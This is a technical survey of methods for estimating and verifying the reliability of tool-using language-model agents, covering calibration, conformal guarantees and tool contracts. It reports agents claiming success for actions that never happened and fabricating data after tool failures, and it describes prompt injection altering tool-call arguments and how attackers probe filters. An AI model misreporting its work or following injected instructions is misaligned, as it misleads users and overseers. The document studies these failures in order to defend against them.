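Agreement between samples worked poorly for two of these agents, which came from a widely used closed family. When Zhao and colleagues ran each model five times, 94–96% of the repeated calls were identical, including mistaken ones. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.62, against 0.72 to 0.77 for the second model. Young's warning that networks can agree and still be wrong also applies to one network that repeats itself. For the two agents from a more variable family, agreement scored 0.76 to 0.81 and the second model did not clearly beat it, though agreement cost several times as much.

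The advantage over stated confidence depended heavily on the task. On 139 hard programming problems, the second model scored 0.825 and the agent's stated confidence scored 0.598, but Zhao and colleagues used a large second model for this test. With a smaller second model, the advantage averaged only 0.022 across five other datasets, although it was statistically significant. To check the values in function calls by the other three agents, they used the score that accounts for the request, and the advantage was larger, at 0.07 to 0.28.

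Zhao and colleagues had the same second model judge the same calls in two ways, by stating a number from 0 to 100 and through its probability of answering "yes". The probability scored 0.09 to 0.18 higher on five of six datasets. The stated number therefore left out some of the model's information about the errors, which helps explain why stated confidence is weak.

The method failed on τ²-bench, where most failures come from the agent leaving out an action. A second model can score a wrong call but not a missing one. The Gemini agent's failure to check for the new folder was such an omission. A second model might not have flagged the moves that followed either. It would have had the same log to work from, and if mkdir really failed silently, moving the files was a sensible next step.

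### Reading the model's activations

A probe can use information that never reaches the model's output. Mammen and colleagues trained probes on three open models with about 7 to 14 billion parameters, which worked through Bash, SQL and Python tasks in at most ten turns. They recorded the last layer's activations at the end of each command and averaged them over the run. They reduced this average to 64 numbers and trained a simple classifier on them to predict whether the run succeeded. They tested the classifier only on runs that were not used to train it.

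They compared this probe with three other measures. One used the average token probability. An earlier method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, looks for patterns in how the outputs and their probabilities change during a run. The last was a second probe, based on how far the activations move from one stage of a run to the next. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC over the nine combinations of model and task:

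| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.454 | 0.702 |
| Patterns in the outputs | 0.575 | 0.800 |
| Movement of the activations | 0.624 | 0.786 |
| Activations at each command | 0.650 | 0.842 |

The probe of activations at each command was the best measure in eight of the nine combinations. The exception was the weakest model on Bash, where it succeeded on about 45 of only 200 tasks, so chance may explain the result.

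These results are better than those of any measure that takes little computation on τ²-bench, but the tasks are shorter, and Mammen and colleagues gave each probe an advantage by testing it on the same model and kind of task they had trained it on. An operator would need hundreds of labelled runs of the task in question to train a probe, and the results do not show that one trained on SQL would work on file management. The score they tested also averages over all the commands in a run, so it is available only after those commands have taken effect.

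A probe could also predict success well by recognising hard tasks, even if the model does not represent whether a particular command worked. Such a probe would help in deciding which tasks to delegate, but it would not have identified mkdir as the step that failed.

### Which tools make an agent overconfident

Tools give an agent evidence, and good evidence should lower its confidence in wrong answers. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, found that this depends on the tool. They tested a model with 3 billion parameters in three versions, one without tools, one instructed to use a tool and one trained to use it. The tool was web search for general-knowledge questions and a code interpreter for mathematics. They then took the questions that all three versions got wrong and averaged the confidence that each version stated:

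| Tool and test | No tool | Instructed to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| Search, HotpotQA | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| Code, AIME 2025 | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| Code, MATH-500 | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and the code interpreter made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues argue that search returns noisy text that an agent can take as support for its answer, while an interpreter gives definite feedback. A search engine nearly always returns something that looks relevant, but a faulty program often stops with an error.

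The difference is smaller than the word "dichotomy" suggests. Even when trained to use a code interpreter, the model was on average at least 86% confident in its wrong answers. The experiment changed both the tool and the subject, so part of the effect may come from the difference between trivia and mathematics. Telling the model to use code without training it to do so cut its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12.2% to 4.4%, so some of the lost confidence may come from its trouble with the tool.

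Xuan and colleagues class tools that execute code or database queries among those that restrain a model's confidence. The Gemini agent's shell commands also execute and return definite results, yet the agent went wrong at the first command. Definite feedback helps only if the tool reports the failure and the agent reads the report.

Training can improve stated confidence. A common reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between that result and the stated confidence q. The drawback is that a correct answer with a confidence of 0 earns nothing, the same as a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Xuan and colleagues therefore tried a reward that keeps the two apart:

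correct answer: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)

wrong answer: −β₂q²

Every correct answer now earns at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0. If β₁ and β₂ are equal, an agent earns the most on average by stating its true chance of being right. If β₁ were twice β₂, an agent that is right half the time would earn the most on average by stating 67% confidence, so the reward would encourage overconfidence.

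Training with confidence-based rewards cut search agents' calibration error by up to 68% and raised their AUROC by up to 17% relative to the baselines. The gains carried over from a fixed copy of Wikipedia to live web search.

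## Combining uncertainty over a language-model agent's run

The simplest way to calculate confidence in a whole run is to multiply the confidences in its steps. If a run needs 20 steps and the agent is 99% confident in each, the product is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. This is correct only if the stated confidences are accurate and the steps succeed or fail independently.

### Two errors in the product

Multiplying per-step success probabilities compounds slight overconfidence. If an agent estimates that each of 20 independent steps has a 99% chance of success, it will estimate an 82% chance that the whole run succeeds. If the true chance per step is 97%, the run has only a 54% chance, so an error of two percentage points per step becomes an error of more than 27 points for the run.

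The product can also be wrong when every step is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues show this with an agent whose two steps both depend on one toss of a fair coin. The agent is correctly 50% confident in each step, so the product is 1/4. If heads makes both steps succeed, the true chance that the whole run succeeds is 1/2. If the first step needs heads and the second needs tails, the chance is 0.

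For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes,

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With both probabilities at 0.9 and a correlation of 0.5, this gives 85.5%, compared with a product of 81%.

Successes at an agent's steps are often positively correlated because later steps rely on earlier ones. Suppose that creating a folder works 95% of the time, and moving files into it works 99% of the time if the folder exists and never if it doesn't. The move then works 94% of the time overall, which is also the chance that both steps work, since the move can't work without the folder. Multiplying 95% by 94%, as if the steps were independent, gives only 89% because it counts the risk of a missing folder twice. Steps that compete for something are negatively correlated, as when an agent books two passengers separately onto a flight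 that may have only one seat left.

The chain rule of probability gives the exact answer:

P(all steps succeed) = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T

where q_t is the probability that step t succeeds given that every earlier step did. In the folder example this is 0.95 × 0.99. The difficulty is estimating these probabilities for late steps, because only runs with no earlier failure provide evidence. If 5% of the remaining runs fail at each step, only about 77 of 1,000 are left after 50 steps.

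Lin and colleagues measured the errors from overconfidence and from dependence between steps. In one experiment, a model answered chains of four unrelated questions. Its calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 per question, but 0.36 to 0.53 per chain when its confidences were multiplied. Errors appeared correlated in only one of four conditions, in which the model solved mathematics problems in a single shared log, and the correlation of 0.09 was barely distinguishable from zero. Relative to the true success rate in that condition, overconfidence raised the product of the confidences by about 47 percentage points and dependence lowered it by about 5.

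Unrelated questions leave little room for dependence, so Lin and colleagues also used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as finding an object and putting it away. They counted a step as correct if it took the agent no further from its goal, according to an expert planner built into the simulation. For an agent using the model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps gave 49%, but the chance that all 20 were correct was 62%. For 50 steps, the figures were 14% and 27%. The agent was also underconfident about single steps, so assuming independence and using its stated confidences both made the product too low. Lowering those confidences to correct for the overconfidence found in the first experiment would have made the product less accurate.

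### Agents that can retry

The chain rule gives the chance that every step succeeds. This equals the chance of completing the task only if any failed step ruins the run. Many agents can read an error message and try again. If each attempt at a command works 90% of the time, an agent that gets one attempt at each of 20 commands completes them all only 12% of the time. With up to three independent attempts at each, it completes them all 98% of the time. Retrying helps only if the agent notices the failure and another attempt could work. It doesn't help when a file copy stops early without an error, and it helps little when the copy stops because the disk is full.

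Lin and colleagues note that the formula applies again if a step counts as successful whenever the run can still succeed afterwards. But nobody can observe during a run whether it can still succeed, and estimating that is the original problem.

Another option is to model the run as movement between a few situations. Lin and colleagues describe a method of this kind that Tran-Truong and Le published in 2026, based on a Markov chain, in which the chance of each move depends only on the current situation. For example, suppose that at each step an agent that is on track finishes the task with probability 0.10, makes an error with probability 0.05, and otherwise stays on track. An agent that has made an error gets back on track with probability 0.60, fails for good with probability 0.10, and otherwise remains in difficulty. If r₁ and r₂ are the chances of eventual success from the two situations,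 then

r₁ = 0.10 + 0.85r₁ + 0.05r₂

r₂ = 0.60r₁ + 0.30r₂

Solving these equations gives 93% for an agent that is on track and 80% for one that has made an error. The same kind of calculation gives the expected time to failure and shows which transition matters most.

The result depends on how well the situations are chosen. An agent whose copy has silently failed appears to be on track. The example also has no limit on the number of steps, whereas the 50-step limit mattered in ALFWorld. The Qwen agent made at least one wrong step in 201 of its 512 runs. It recovered in about 60% of these runs but completed the task in only 10%, compared with about 78% of the runs without a wrong step. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the steps spent on recovery. Part of the difference may arise because agents make more mistakes on harder tasks.

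### SAUP: weighting the steps

Early research on whole runs mostly combined step scores without estimating a probability of success. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, gave each step a weight that depends on how well the run seems to be going. Their agents answered questions by repeatedly writing a thought, taking an action such as a web search, and reading the result. SAUP calculates the overall uncertainty in four stages:

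1. Compute each step's uncertainty U from the average log probability of the tokens in the thought and action.
2. Use a small language model to measure how far the run so far has drifted from the question, and how poorly the latest result matches the action.
3. Feed these distances into a hidden Markov model, which infers whether the agent is on the right path, moderately off it or far off it, and assigns the step a weight W.
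4. Combine the N steps as √((1/N) · Σ(W·U)²), a weighted root mean square.

A root mean square gives the most uncertain steps more influence than an ordinary average does. For uncertainties of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9 with equal weights, the ordinary average is 0.30 and the root mean square is 0.46.

The tests used three models, Llama 3 in two sizes and GPT-4o, on three sets of questions. HotpotQA and StrategyQA require combining several facts, and MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on many subjects. The table averages the AUROC, the measure of how well a score ranks successes above failures, over all nine combinations:

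| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last step only | 0.626 |
| All steps, equal weights | 0.668 |
| More weight on later steps | 0.687 |
| Weights taken directly from the distances | 0.726 |
| Weights from the hidden Markov model | 0.735 |

Most of the improvement came from including every step and using the distances. The hidden Markov model added only 0.009 on average, although it was the part that required hand-labeled examples. The distances probably work well here because a search result unrelated to the question is a sign of trouble. They may be less useful for shell commands, since a successful copy often prints nothing.

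### UProp: doubt inherited from earlier decisions

In *UProp*, Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025) object that SAUP needs labelled examples from the tasks at hand and has no principled account of how uncertainty spreads. They divide the uncertainty of each decision into an intrinsic part, which remains once the earlier decisions are fixed, and an extrinsic part. The extrinsic part is the mutual information between the current decision and the earlier ones, which measures how much knowing the earlier decisions would reduce uncertainty about the current one.

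Suppose an agent is equally likely to choose either of two search terms, and each term always leads it to a different answer. Once it has searched, it has no doubt about what to write, so the intrinsic part of its uncertainty is zero, and a measure applied only to the last step would also be zero. The extrinsic part, which comes from the choice of search term, is one bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

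Calculating the extrinsic part exactly would mean exploring every possible sequence of decisions. UProp instead samples ten alternative decisions at each step, picks one at random, carries it out and continues. It repeats the run ten times. The more the alternatives at a step differ from the decision taken, the more uncertainty carries over to later steps. UProp then adds the two parts, adjusts for the length of the run and averages over the runs that end in the answer in question.

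Duan and colleagues measure how similar decisions are by comparing their text. Two commands that differ by one letter in a folder's name look almost identical by this measure but can have very different effects.

The UProp paper tested five models on StrategyQA and on Linux tasks from AgentBench, a set of tests for agents. On the Linux tasks, UProp had an average AUROC of 0.771, compared with 0.748 for the best simpler method, which averages the entropy of the sampled decisions over the steps. On StrategyQA the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. Removing UProp's extrinsic part, which accounts for inherited uncertainty, lowered its AUROC on the Linux tasks by 0.044 to 0.067. But this reduced version did worse than simply averaging the entropy, so UProp's advantage of 0.023 over that average is a fairer measure of what it adds.

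The method takes a lot of compute, since a five-step task needs about 500 samples from the model. It also has to repeat the task, so ten sampled runs of the folder example could delete the folder ten times unless each run had its own copy of the computer.

UProp also assumes that an agent's decisions completely determine what its tools return. It therefore measures uncertainty about what the agent will do but not about what a command has done. If an agent would issue the same copy command in every run, UProp gives a low uncertainty even if such copies often stop halfway.

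### How a state filter differs

A robot's Kalman filter alternates between prediction, which increases uncertainty, and observation, which reduces it. Suppose the robot approaching the shelf estimates its distance with a standard deviation of 0.10 m. Driving forward adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.05 m, which raises the total to 0.112 m. A new camera measurement with a standard deviation of 0.10 m then lowers it to 0.075 m.

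The product of step confidences has no equivalent of the second stage. Suppose an agent has finished 20 steps, and both the true chance that its work is correct and the product of its confidences are 82%. It then runs a test that always passes if the work is correct and passes 5% of the time if it is not. If the test passes, Bayes' rule raises the chance that the work is correct to 99%. But if the agent was 99% confident in running the test, multiplying by that confidence lowers the product to 81%.

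An observation can also increase doubt. If the free space on the other disk has barely changed, an agent that was 98% sure its copy had succeeded should become much less sure. The filter's standard deviation, however, shrinks by the same amount whatever the camera measures, so an agent needs a full belief over possible states to handle a surprise.

Updating such a belief requires knowing how likely each observation is in each state. Oh and colleagues point out that a language-model agent's actions and observations are free text, so there is no short list of possibilities to assign probabilities to. A standard filter also cannot represent any uncertainty the agent has about its own reasoning.

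Oh and colleagues found that averaging step uncertainties can be misleading on τ²-bench, the customer-service test. They plotted the average uncertainty of the agents' messages over the course of successful and failed runs, and the two groups overlapped too much to tell apart. On telecom tasks, such as fixing a phone with no mobile data, uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than successful ones. One possible reason is that agents close a conversation with predictable phrases whether or not they have solved the problem.

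Their explanation is that an average treats every action alike. An agent that thinks a problem through alone may become more confident than one that asks the user a question, even if asking leads to success more often. They propose sorting actions into two groups. A database lookup or a question to the user would reduce the total uncertainty by the amount of information gained, provided the action fits the known facts. Thinking, changing a record or reporting a result would increase the total.

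This is closer to a filter, but Oh and colleagues have not tested it. Their formula counts only information about the user's original request. An answer from the user would therefore reduce the total, but a listing of the other disk might hardly change it, because the listing shows whether the copy worked and reveals little about what the user wanted. Lower uncertainty also doesn't always mean a better chance of success. If the listing shows that half the files are missing, the agent is no longer uncertain about the copy because it knows the copy failed.

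### Forecasts during the run

An agent can also state the chance that the whole run will succeed and revise this forecast at every step. Lin and colleagues propose scoring these forecasts with a measure called trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error. They group the forecasts from every step of every run into ten bands, such as 60% to 70%. For each band, they calculate the gap between the average forecast and the share of forecasts that came from successful runs. The score is the average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each band.

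Pooling the steps in this way can hide large errors. Suppose an agent always forecasts a 60% chance of success. Of 100 forecasts made early in a run, 70 come from runs that succeed. Of 50 made late, 20 do. In total, 90 of the 150 forecasts come from successful runs, which is 60%, so the pooled score is perfect. But the agent is 10 points too pessimistic early on and 20 points too optimistic later.

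Lin and colleagues found late overconfidence in all four of their tests. The table shows the average forecast minus the success rate, in percentage points:

| Model and task | Early in the run | Late in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +30.1 | +83.2 |

In the last ten steps of its longest runs, the Llama agent's average forecast of success must have been at least 83%, while at most 17% of those runs succeeded. Gemini's figure for late steps is less reliable because it comes from only 13 forecasts.

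A standard correction uses past runs to replace each forecast with the success rate that usually follows it. For Qwen2.5-32B, this cut the pooled error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left overconfidence late in the run almost unchanged, because it corrected an 80% forecast the same way at the first step as at the sixth.

A long run can itself be a warning. In ALFWorld, successful runs tend to finish early and failing ones continue towards the 50-step limit. Lin and colleagues therefore compared the forecasts with a simple baseline that predicts success from the current step number alone:

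| Model and task | AUROC, agent's forecast | AUROC, product of step confidences | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.591 | 0.630 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.533 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.293 | 0.662 | 0.768 |

The Llama agent's forecasts were worse than chance because they tended to be higher in runs that failed. On HotpotQA, about two-thirds of Qwen's runs took exactly three steps, so the step number was a weak predictor, and the forecast's small advantage over it could be due to chance. Gemini's runs were even shorter. Its forecasts ranked runs significantly better than the step number did, but they were poorly calibrated.

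The baseline must use only what an operator would know during the run. On HotpotQA, 77% of Qwen's three-step runs succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. A baseline that used each run's final length had an AUROC of 0.645, but an operator can't know that length until the run ends.

The product's stronger ranking on ALFWorld may also be partly due to run length. Each added step lowers the product, so longer runs tend to have lower products even if the step confidences contain no useful information. Neither ALFWorld model has more than 9 billion parameters, and Lin and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro only on the short task, so these results don't show how well the strongest models forecast long runs.

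## Coverage guarantees and contracts for tool-using agents

An agent's confidence scores can support a guarantee even when they are badly calibrated. Conformal prediction, which sets a robot's safety margin from recorded errors, can also set how confident a language model must be to act without help. Contracts require software to check certain conditions before a tool call and the call's effects afterwards, regardless of the agent's confidence.

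### KnowNo: acting alone when one option remains

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply conformal prediction to planning with a language model. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The paper's system, KnowNo, decides whether the robot should choose a bowl or ask.

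KnowNo turns planning into a multiple-choice question because the probability of a whole sentence depends on its length and wording. The model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds E, "an option not listed here". The model then picks a letter, and the probability it assigns to each letter serves as its confidence in that option.

To set the threshold, engineers label the right option in 400 example scenarios. Each scenario's score is 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option. For a risk of 15%, the usual conformal rule takes the 341st smallest score. If that score is 0.90, KnowNo keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.10. Suppose the model gives 0.62 to the plastic bowl, 0.30 to the metal bowl and less than 0.10 to everything else. Two options remain, so the robot asks the person to choose. If only one had remained, the robot would have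 carried it out. (Ren and colleagues use a slightly stricter rank, to be 99% sure that the limit holds for their particular 400 scenarios.)

If the right option is in the set, either it is the only one or the person picks it. The plan can therefore fail only when the set omits the right option, which happens at most 15% of the time with an 85% target. This holds even for a poor model, but a poor model needs more help. In a kitchen task with that target, GPT-3.5 produced a correct plan 87% of the time, even though it tended to favour the letters D and E. However, it needed help in 86% of trials, compared with 67% for the main model.

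In a task with several steps, each action changes what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole sequences in which every earlier step was correct, and score each sequence by the lowest confidence the model assigned to a right option. If those confidences are 0.80, 0.35 and 0.60, the sequence's score is 0.35. When the lowest confidence is above the threshold, all the others are too, so a single risk limit covers the entire task.

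They tested this on a robot arm that sorted three toy foods according to a person's preferences, only some of which they gave to the model. The target was 75%:

| Method | Plan correct | Task completed | Trials with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Uncalibrated sets, tuned to match KnowNo's plans | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| No help | 41% | 38% | 0% |

KnowNo's guarantee covers the plan but not its execution, so a trial can still fail when the robot chooses the right step but doesn't carry it out. The robot asked for help in 92% of trials. If it had asked only when its plan was wrong, it could have raised its success rate from 41% to 75% by asking in about a third of trials.

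### From robot plans to pipelines and tool calls

*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) extends KnowNo to teams of robots. If five robots each choose from ten actions, there are 100,000 possible combinations, so the robots choose in turn, each with its own prediction set. The user can then see which robot's choice is uncertain.

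*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) applies a similar idea to pipelines, in which several models process a text one after another. The test pipeline finds names in news text, links them to database entries and assigns each a type. In a synthetic test with six stages, each calibrated separately at 90%, all six sets contained the right answer only 53% of the time, which is what independent errors would give (0.9⁶). *PASC* instead scores each text by its worst stage, the counterpart of KnowNo's lowest confidence.

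At a 90% target, this covered all three stages 96.4% of the time. Every failure was in the 20% of texts where the first model was least confident, where coverage was only 82%. At an 80% target, overall coverage was 76.6%. The conformal guarantee holds at every level, so the shortfall probably comes from chance or from a difference between the calibration and test texts. Kotte argues that the approach also suits agents. However, the stages in these tests always ran in the same order, whereas an agent chooses its next step after seeing the last result.

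Other recent work limits the rate of harmful actions instead of building sets. *CORA* (2026) does this for agents that operate phone apps. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) does it for the separate arguments of a tool call, such as the recipient and body of an email. The second paper addresses prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads. An argument counts as violated if the hidden instructions change it against the user's intent.

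A limit on the violation rate across all arguments can allow a much higher rate among the dangerous ones. In these tests, about 12% of arguments were targets, such as recipients or payment accounts. If at most 1% of all arguments may be violated and every violation involves a target, about 8% of targets can be violated. On one benchmark, a controller with a 10% overall limit had a violation rate of only 2.9% but let through every attacked target.

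Rahman and colleagues therefore give each role its own limit and threshold. A detector scores how closely an argument resembles untrusted text rather than the user's request, and software blocks or replaces arguments that score above the threshold. A 1% limit needs at least 99 calibration examples for each role. Passwords and other credentials had at most 22, so they had to share a threshold with other high-risk roles, and the certificate covers only that group as a whole.

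In recorded runs from six models, the method cut successful attacks from 39.7% to zero, but it also blocked or changed 30.6% of harmless arguments. When software rejected every flagged call, task completion fell from 35.1% to 9.9%. Restoring a trusted value where possible raised it to 25.2%. These completion rates may be too low, because the agents could not replan after a block.

Rahman and colleagues' guarantee does not cover the choice of tool, the order of calls, or any actions the agent leaves out. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the chosen action. Neither guarantee would help if a coding agent correctly decided to copy a folder but copied only part of it.

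### Failures that look like success

*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) defines a silent failure as a tool call that appears to succeed but returns information unfit for the task, without adequately disclosing the problem. Such failures are common. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent plausible but mistaken requests to 15 public research databases. Eleven ignored part of at least one request and reported success. When a request misnamed a filter, for example, some returned the count for the whole database, which in one case was 691 times too large.

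Agents notice explicit errors more reliably than plausible wrong values. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) inserted faults into tool results in 1,920 trials with six models. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, 58.8% with a plausible wrong value and 26.8% with no inserted fault. An agent's complaint is therefore weak evidence of a silent failure. If 2% of results are silently wrong, a complaint raises the probability that a given result is silently wrong to only about 4%. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the test environments also produce genuine errors, and some complaints in trials with no inserted fault were probably justified.

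An agent that doesn't notice a tool's error may base later steps on it. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that 6–26% of runs with a faulty tool ended in a confident fabrication, usually because the agent accepted the bad data when it first saw them.

The evidence on whether better prompts help is mixed. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state cut this rate about tenfold. But Kraishan found that telling agents to check each result did not improve detection. Naming a failure state gives the agent an acceptable way to report a problem it can infer, but no prompt can help it detect an error that leaves no trace in the result.

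Agents also report actions that never took effect. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' closing messages with the database in simulated customer service. In 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, the agent claimed success, for instance by announcing a refund that did not exist. In telecom, where the simulated user could check the result, agents claimed success in 3% of failed tasks. *From Language to Action* (2026) found similar overconfidence in language models that control a simulated robot.

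Asking another language model to review the run did not solve the problem. On the customer-service tasks, no reviewer scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, where 0.5 is chance. In a separate set of tasks with phone-style apps, many agents claimed to have finished after only reading data. Reviewers did little better than chance on these tasks, even when Advani told them that reading alone cannot change anything. Ordinary software can apply that rule without error by searching the log for a call that writes data. Such a call doesn't prove that the change took effect, so the software must also check the database.

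### What must hold before and after a call

The software counterpart of a perception contract comes from Hoare logic, a 1969 method for proving programs correct. A contract {P} t {Q} means that if the precondition P holds before tool t runs, the postcondition Q will hold afterwards. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives each of an agent's tools such a contract. It keeps a separate record of trusted facts, allows a call only if those facts satisfy the tool's precondition, and adds the result to the record only if it satisfies the postcondition.

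With GPT-5.2, ToolGate completed 15 of 33 repository-management tasks (45%), compared with 13 (39%) for the best alternative. This difference could easily be chance, although ToolGate also led on most of the other tests. A more basic limitation is that its postconditions mostly check the format, type and range of what the tool returns, so a copy command that stops halfway and reports success could pass all of them.

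For the folder, the postcondition has to describe the disk instead of the command's output:

| | Copying the folder | Deleting the original |
|---|---|---|
| Must hold before | The destination is on another disk with enough free space | The copy is complete, and this is the folder the user meant |
| Must hold after | Both folders contain the same files with the same contents | The original is gone and the copy is intact |
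| Evidence | Disk identifiers, free space, file names, counts and checksums | A fresh comparison before deleting, the user's request, and a check of both locations afterwards |

A checksum is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. If two files have the same modern checksum, they are almost certainly identical. The program must compute the codes by reading both folders, because a number that the copy command reports about itself would not be independent evidence. Even then, some mistakes pass:

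| What went wrong | Do the file counts match? | Do the checksums match? |
|---|---|---|
| The copy stopped after 31 of 40 files | No | No |
| The last file was cut short | Yes | No |
| The "other disk" is a shortcut to the original | Yes | Yes |
| The user meant a different folder | Yes | Yes |

In the third case, the program compares the folder with itself, so the agent also needs to confirm that the two locations are on different disks. In the fourth, only the user can supply the evidence. The comparison can also go out of date if someone edits the original before the agent deletes it. Making the original read-only before comparing the folders prevents this.

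Engineers can test a camera's contract only on sample images, but software can often check a tool's contract on the very call that matters.

In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) tested postconditions on calls that end ambiguously. For instance, a request to send a message may time out after the server has sent it, and an agent that simply retries will send it twice. Their wrapper first checks the server's state to see whether the postcondition is true, false or unknown, and retries only if it is false. Every attempt also carries an idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognise a repeated request and ignore it.

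In simulated tasks with frequent faults, this cut the share of runs with duplicate actions from 72% to 20% for activating a customer account and from 76% to 20% for recording an invoice. Some of the remaining duplicates probably came from outdated reads. Many services take a moment to show a change, so a check made too early misses it and triggers a needless retry. In a separate comparison, checking without ever retrying did at least as well as checking and then retrying.

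The experiment also shows that a contract can omit a task requirement. Mansoor and colleagues warn that checking whether an invoice record exists is not enough, because the record may lack an amount. But their postcondition for activating a customer checks only the account's status and activation date, so a run that sends two welcome messages can satisfy it even though the task requires exactly one.

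### Who acts on a failed check

A check helps only if failing it stops the agent. Dip and colleagues tested this with SilentGuard, which they built into the harness, the software that runs an agent's tool calls. Suppose a catalogue has 120 human samples, of which 30 are from the liver. If the service ignores a misnamed liver filter, it reports 120 human liver samples. The harness then asks for human samples that are not from the liver. A working service would report 30 and 90, which add up to the full 120. The faulty one ignores the filter again and reports another 120, so the check fails because the two counts add up to 240.

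The table gives the share of faulty runs in which the agent reported a wrong count:

| Response to a failed check | Seven open models, average | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Warn the agent | 70.1% | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Warn it and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| Withhold the count | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

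Most models reported the number despite the warning, although the open models' stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43. In the folder case, the harness should therefore block the delete command until the comparison passes, whatever the agent concludes.

SilentGuard mostly replaces wrong answers with no answer. In faulty runs, the open models' correct answers also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%. A version that tried to repair the counts recovered more correct answers, but it marked 49 wrong counts as verified on six kinds of fault that Dip and colleagues devised after finalizing the design. Some of these new faults kept the sums consistent, so SilentGuard itself still let through wrong answers in 24.5% of those tests, down from 61.1% without it.

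### Calibration data that go out of date

A conformal guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, but agents' tasks, tools and models change often. Lin and colleagues add that many methods for estimating uncertainty assume independent and identically distributed data, which an agent interacting with its environment over many steps generally does not produce.

A new model can invalidate a threshold even if the tasks stay the same. Suppose KnowNo's threshold is 0.10, and a newer model assigns 0.95 confidence to its top-ranked option whether or not that option is right. Whenever the top-ranked option is wrong, the right one has a confidence of at most 0.05 and is left out of the set, so the robot carries out the wrong step without asking. Engineers therefore have to rerun the calibration scenarios with the new model, and relabel them if it writes different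 options.

Rahman and colleagues show that if a threshold keeps the violation rate below α on the old distribution, the rate on the new one is at most α plus the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. With a limit of 2% and a distance of 0.10, the bound is 12%. Operators seldom know this distance, so the bound mainly shows why they need to recalibrate. Even without recalibration, thresholds set separately for each role met a 2% limit in all 24 tests on unfamiliar sets of tools.

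*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) instead uses adaptive conformal inference to adjust the threshold after feedback on each output. Silent failures undermine this approach because a copy that stops halfway counts as a success in the feedback if nobody checks it.

### Actions without a natural distance

A robot's error in metres is an obvious conformal score, but text has no equally obvious one. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) points out that a right answer can take many equivalent forms, so a score based on the probability of all of them is impractical to compute. Methods that build prediction sets from a few sampled answers cannot include the right answer more often than the samples do.

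Sets of single tokens avoid both problems but can be too large to be useful. In *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025), a standard method with a 90% coverage target produced sets that contained the correct token 91.2% of the time but averaged 847 tokens each.

KnowNo's multiple-choice format works because it reduces free text to a choice among five letters. If the model doesn't list the right step, the correct answer becomes option E and the person has to supply the step. Contracts don't need a measure of distance between commands because they compare the resulting states. For example, the same checksums can verify the result of any copying program.

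### Tool output written by an adversary

A limit on average risk assumes that nobody is looking for cases where the system fails. Suppose a filter misses 2% of malicious messages. If an attacker sends 100 different messages, each with an independent 2% chance of getting through, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. An attacker who can test messages against the filter first may need to send only one.

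Rahman and colleagues tested their defence against an attacker who picked the least detectable of several successful messages. Their separate thresholds let through no violations of target arguments, while a simpler defence with a fixed threshold let through 3.6–6.5%. They excluded attackers who optimise the text using the model's gradients or tamper with the calibration data.

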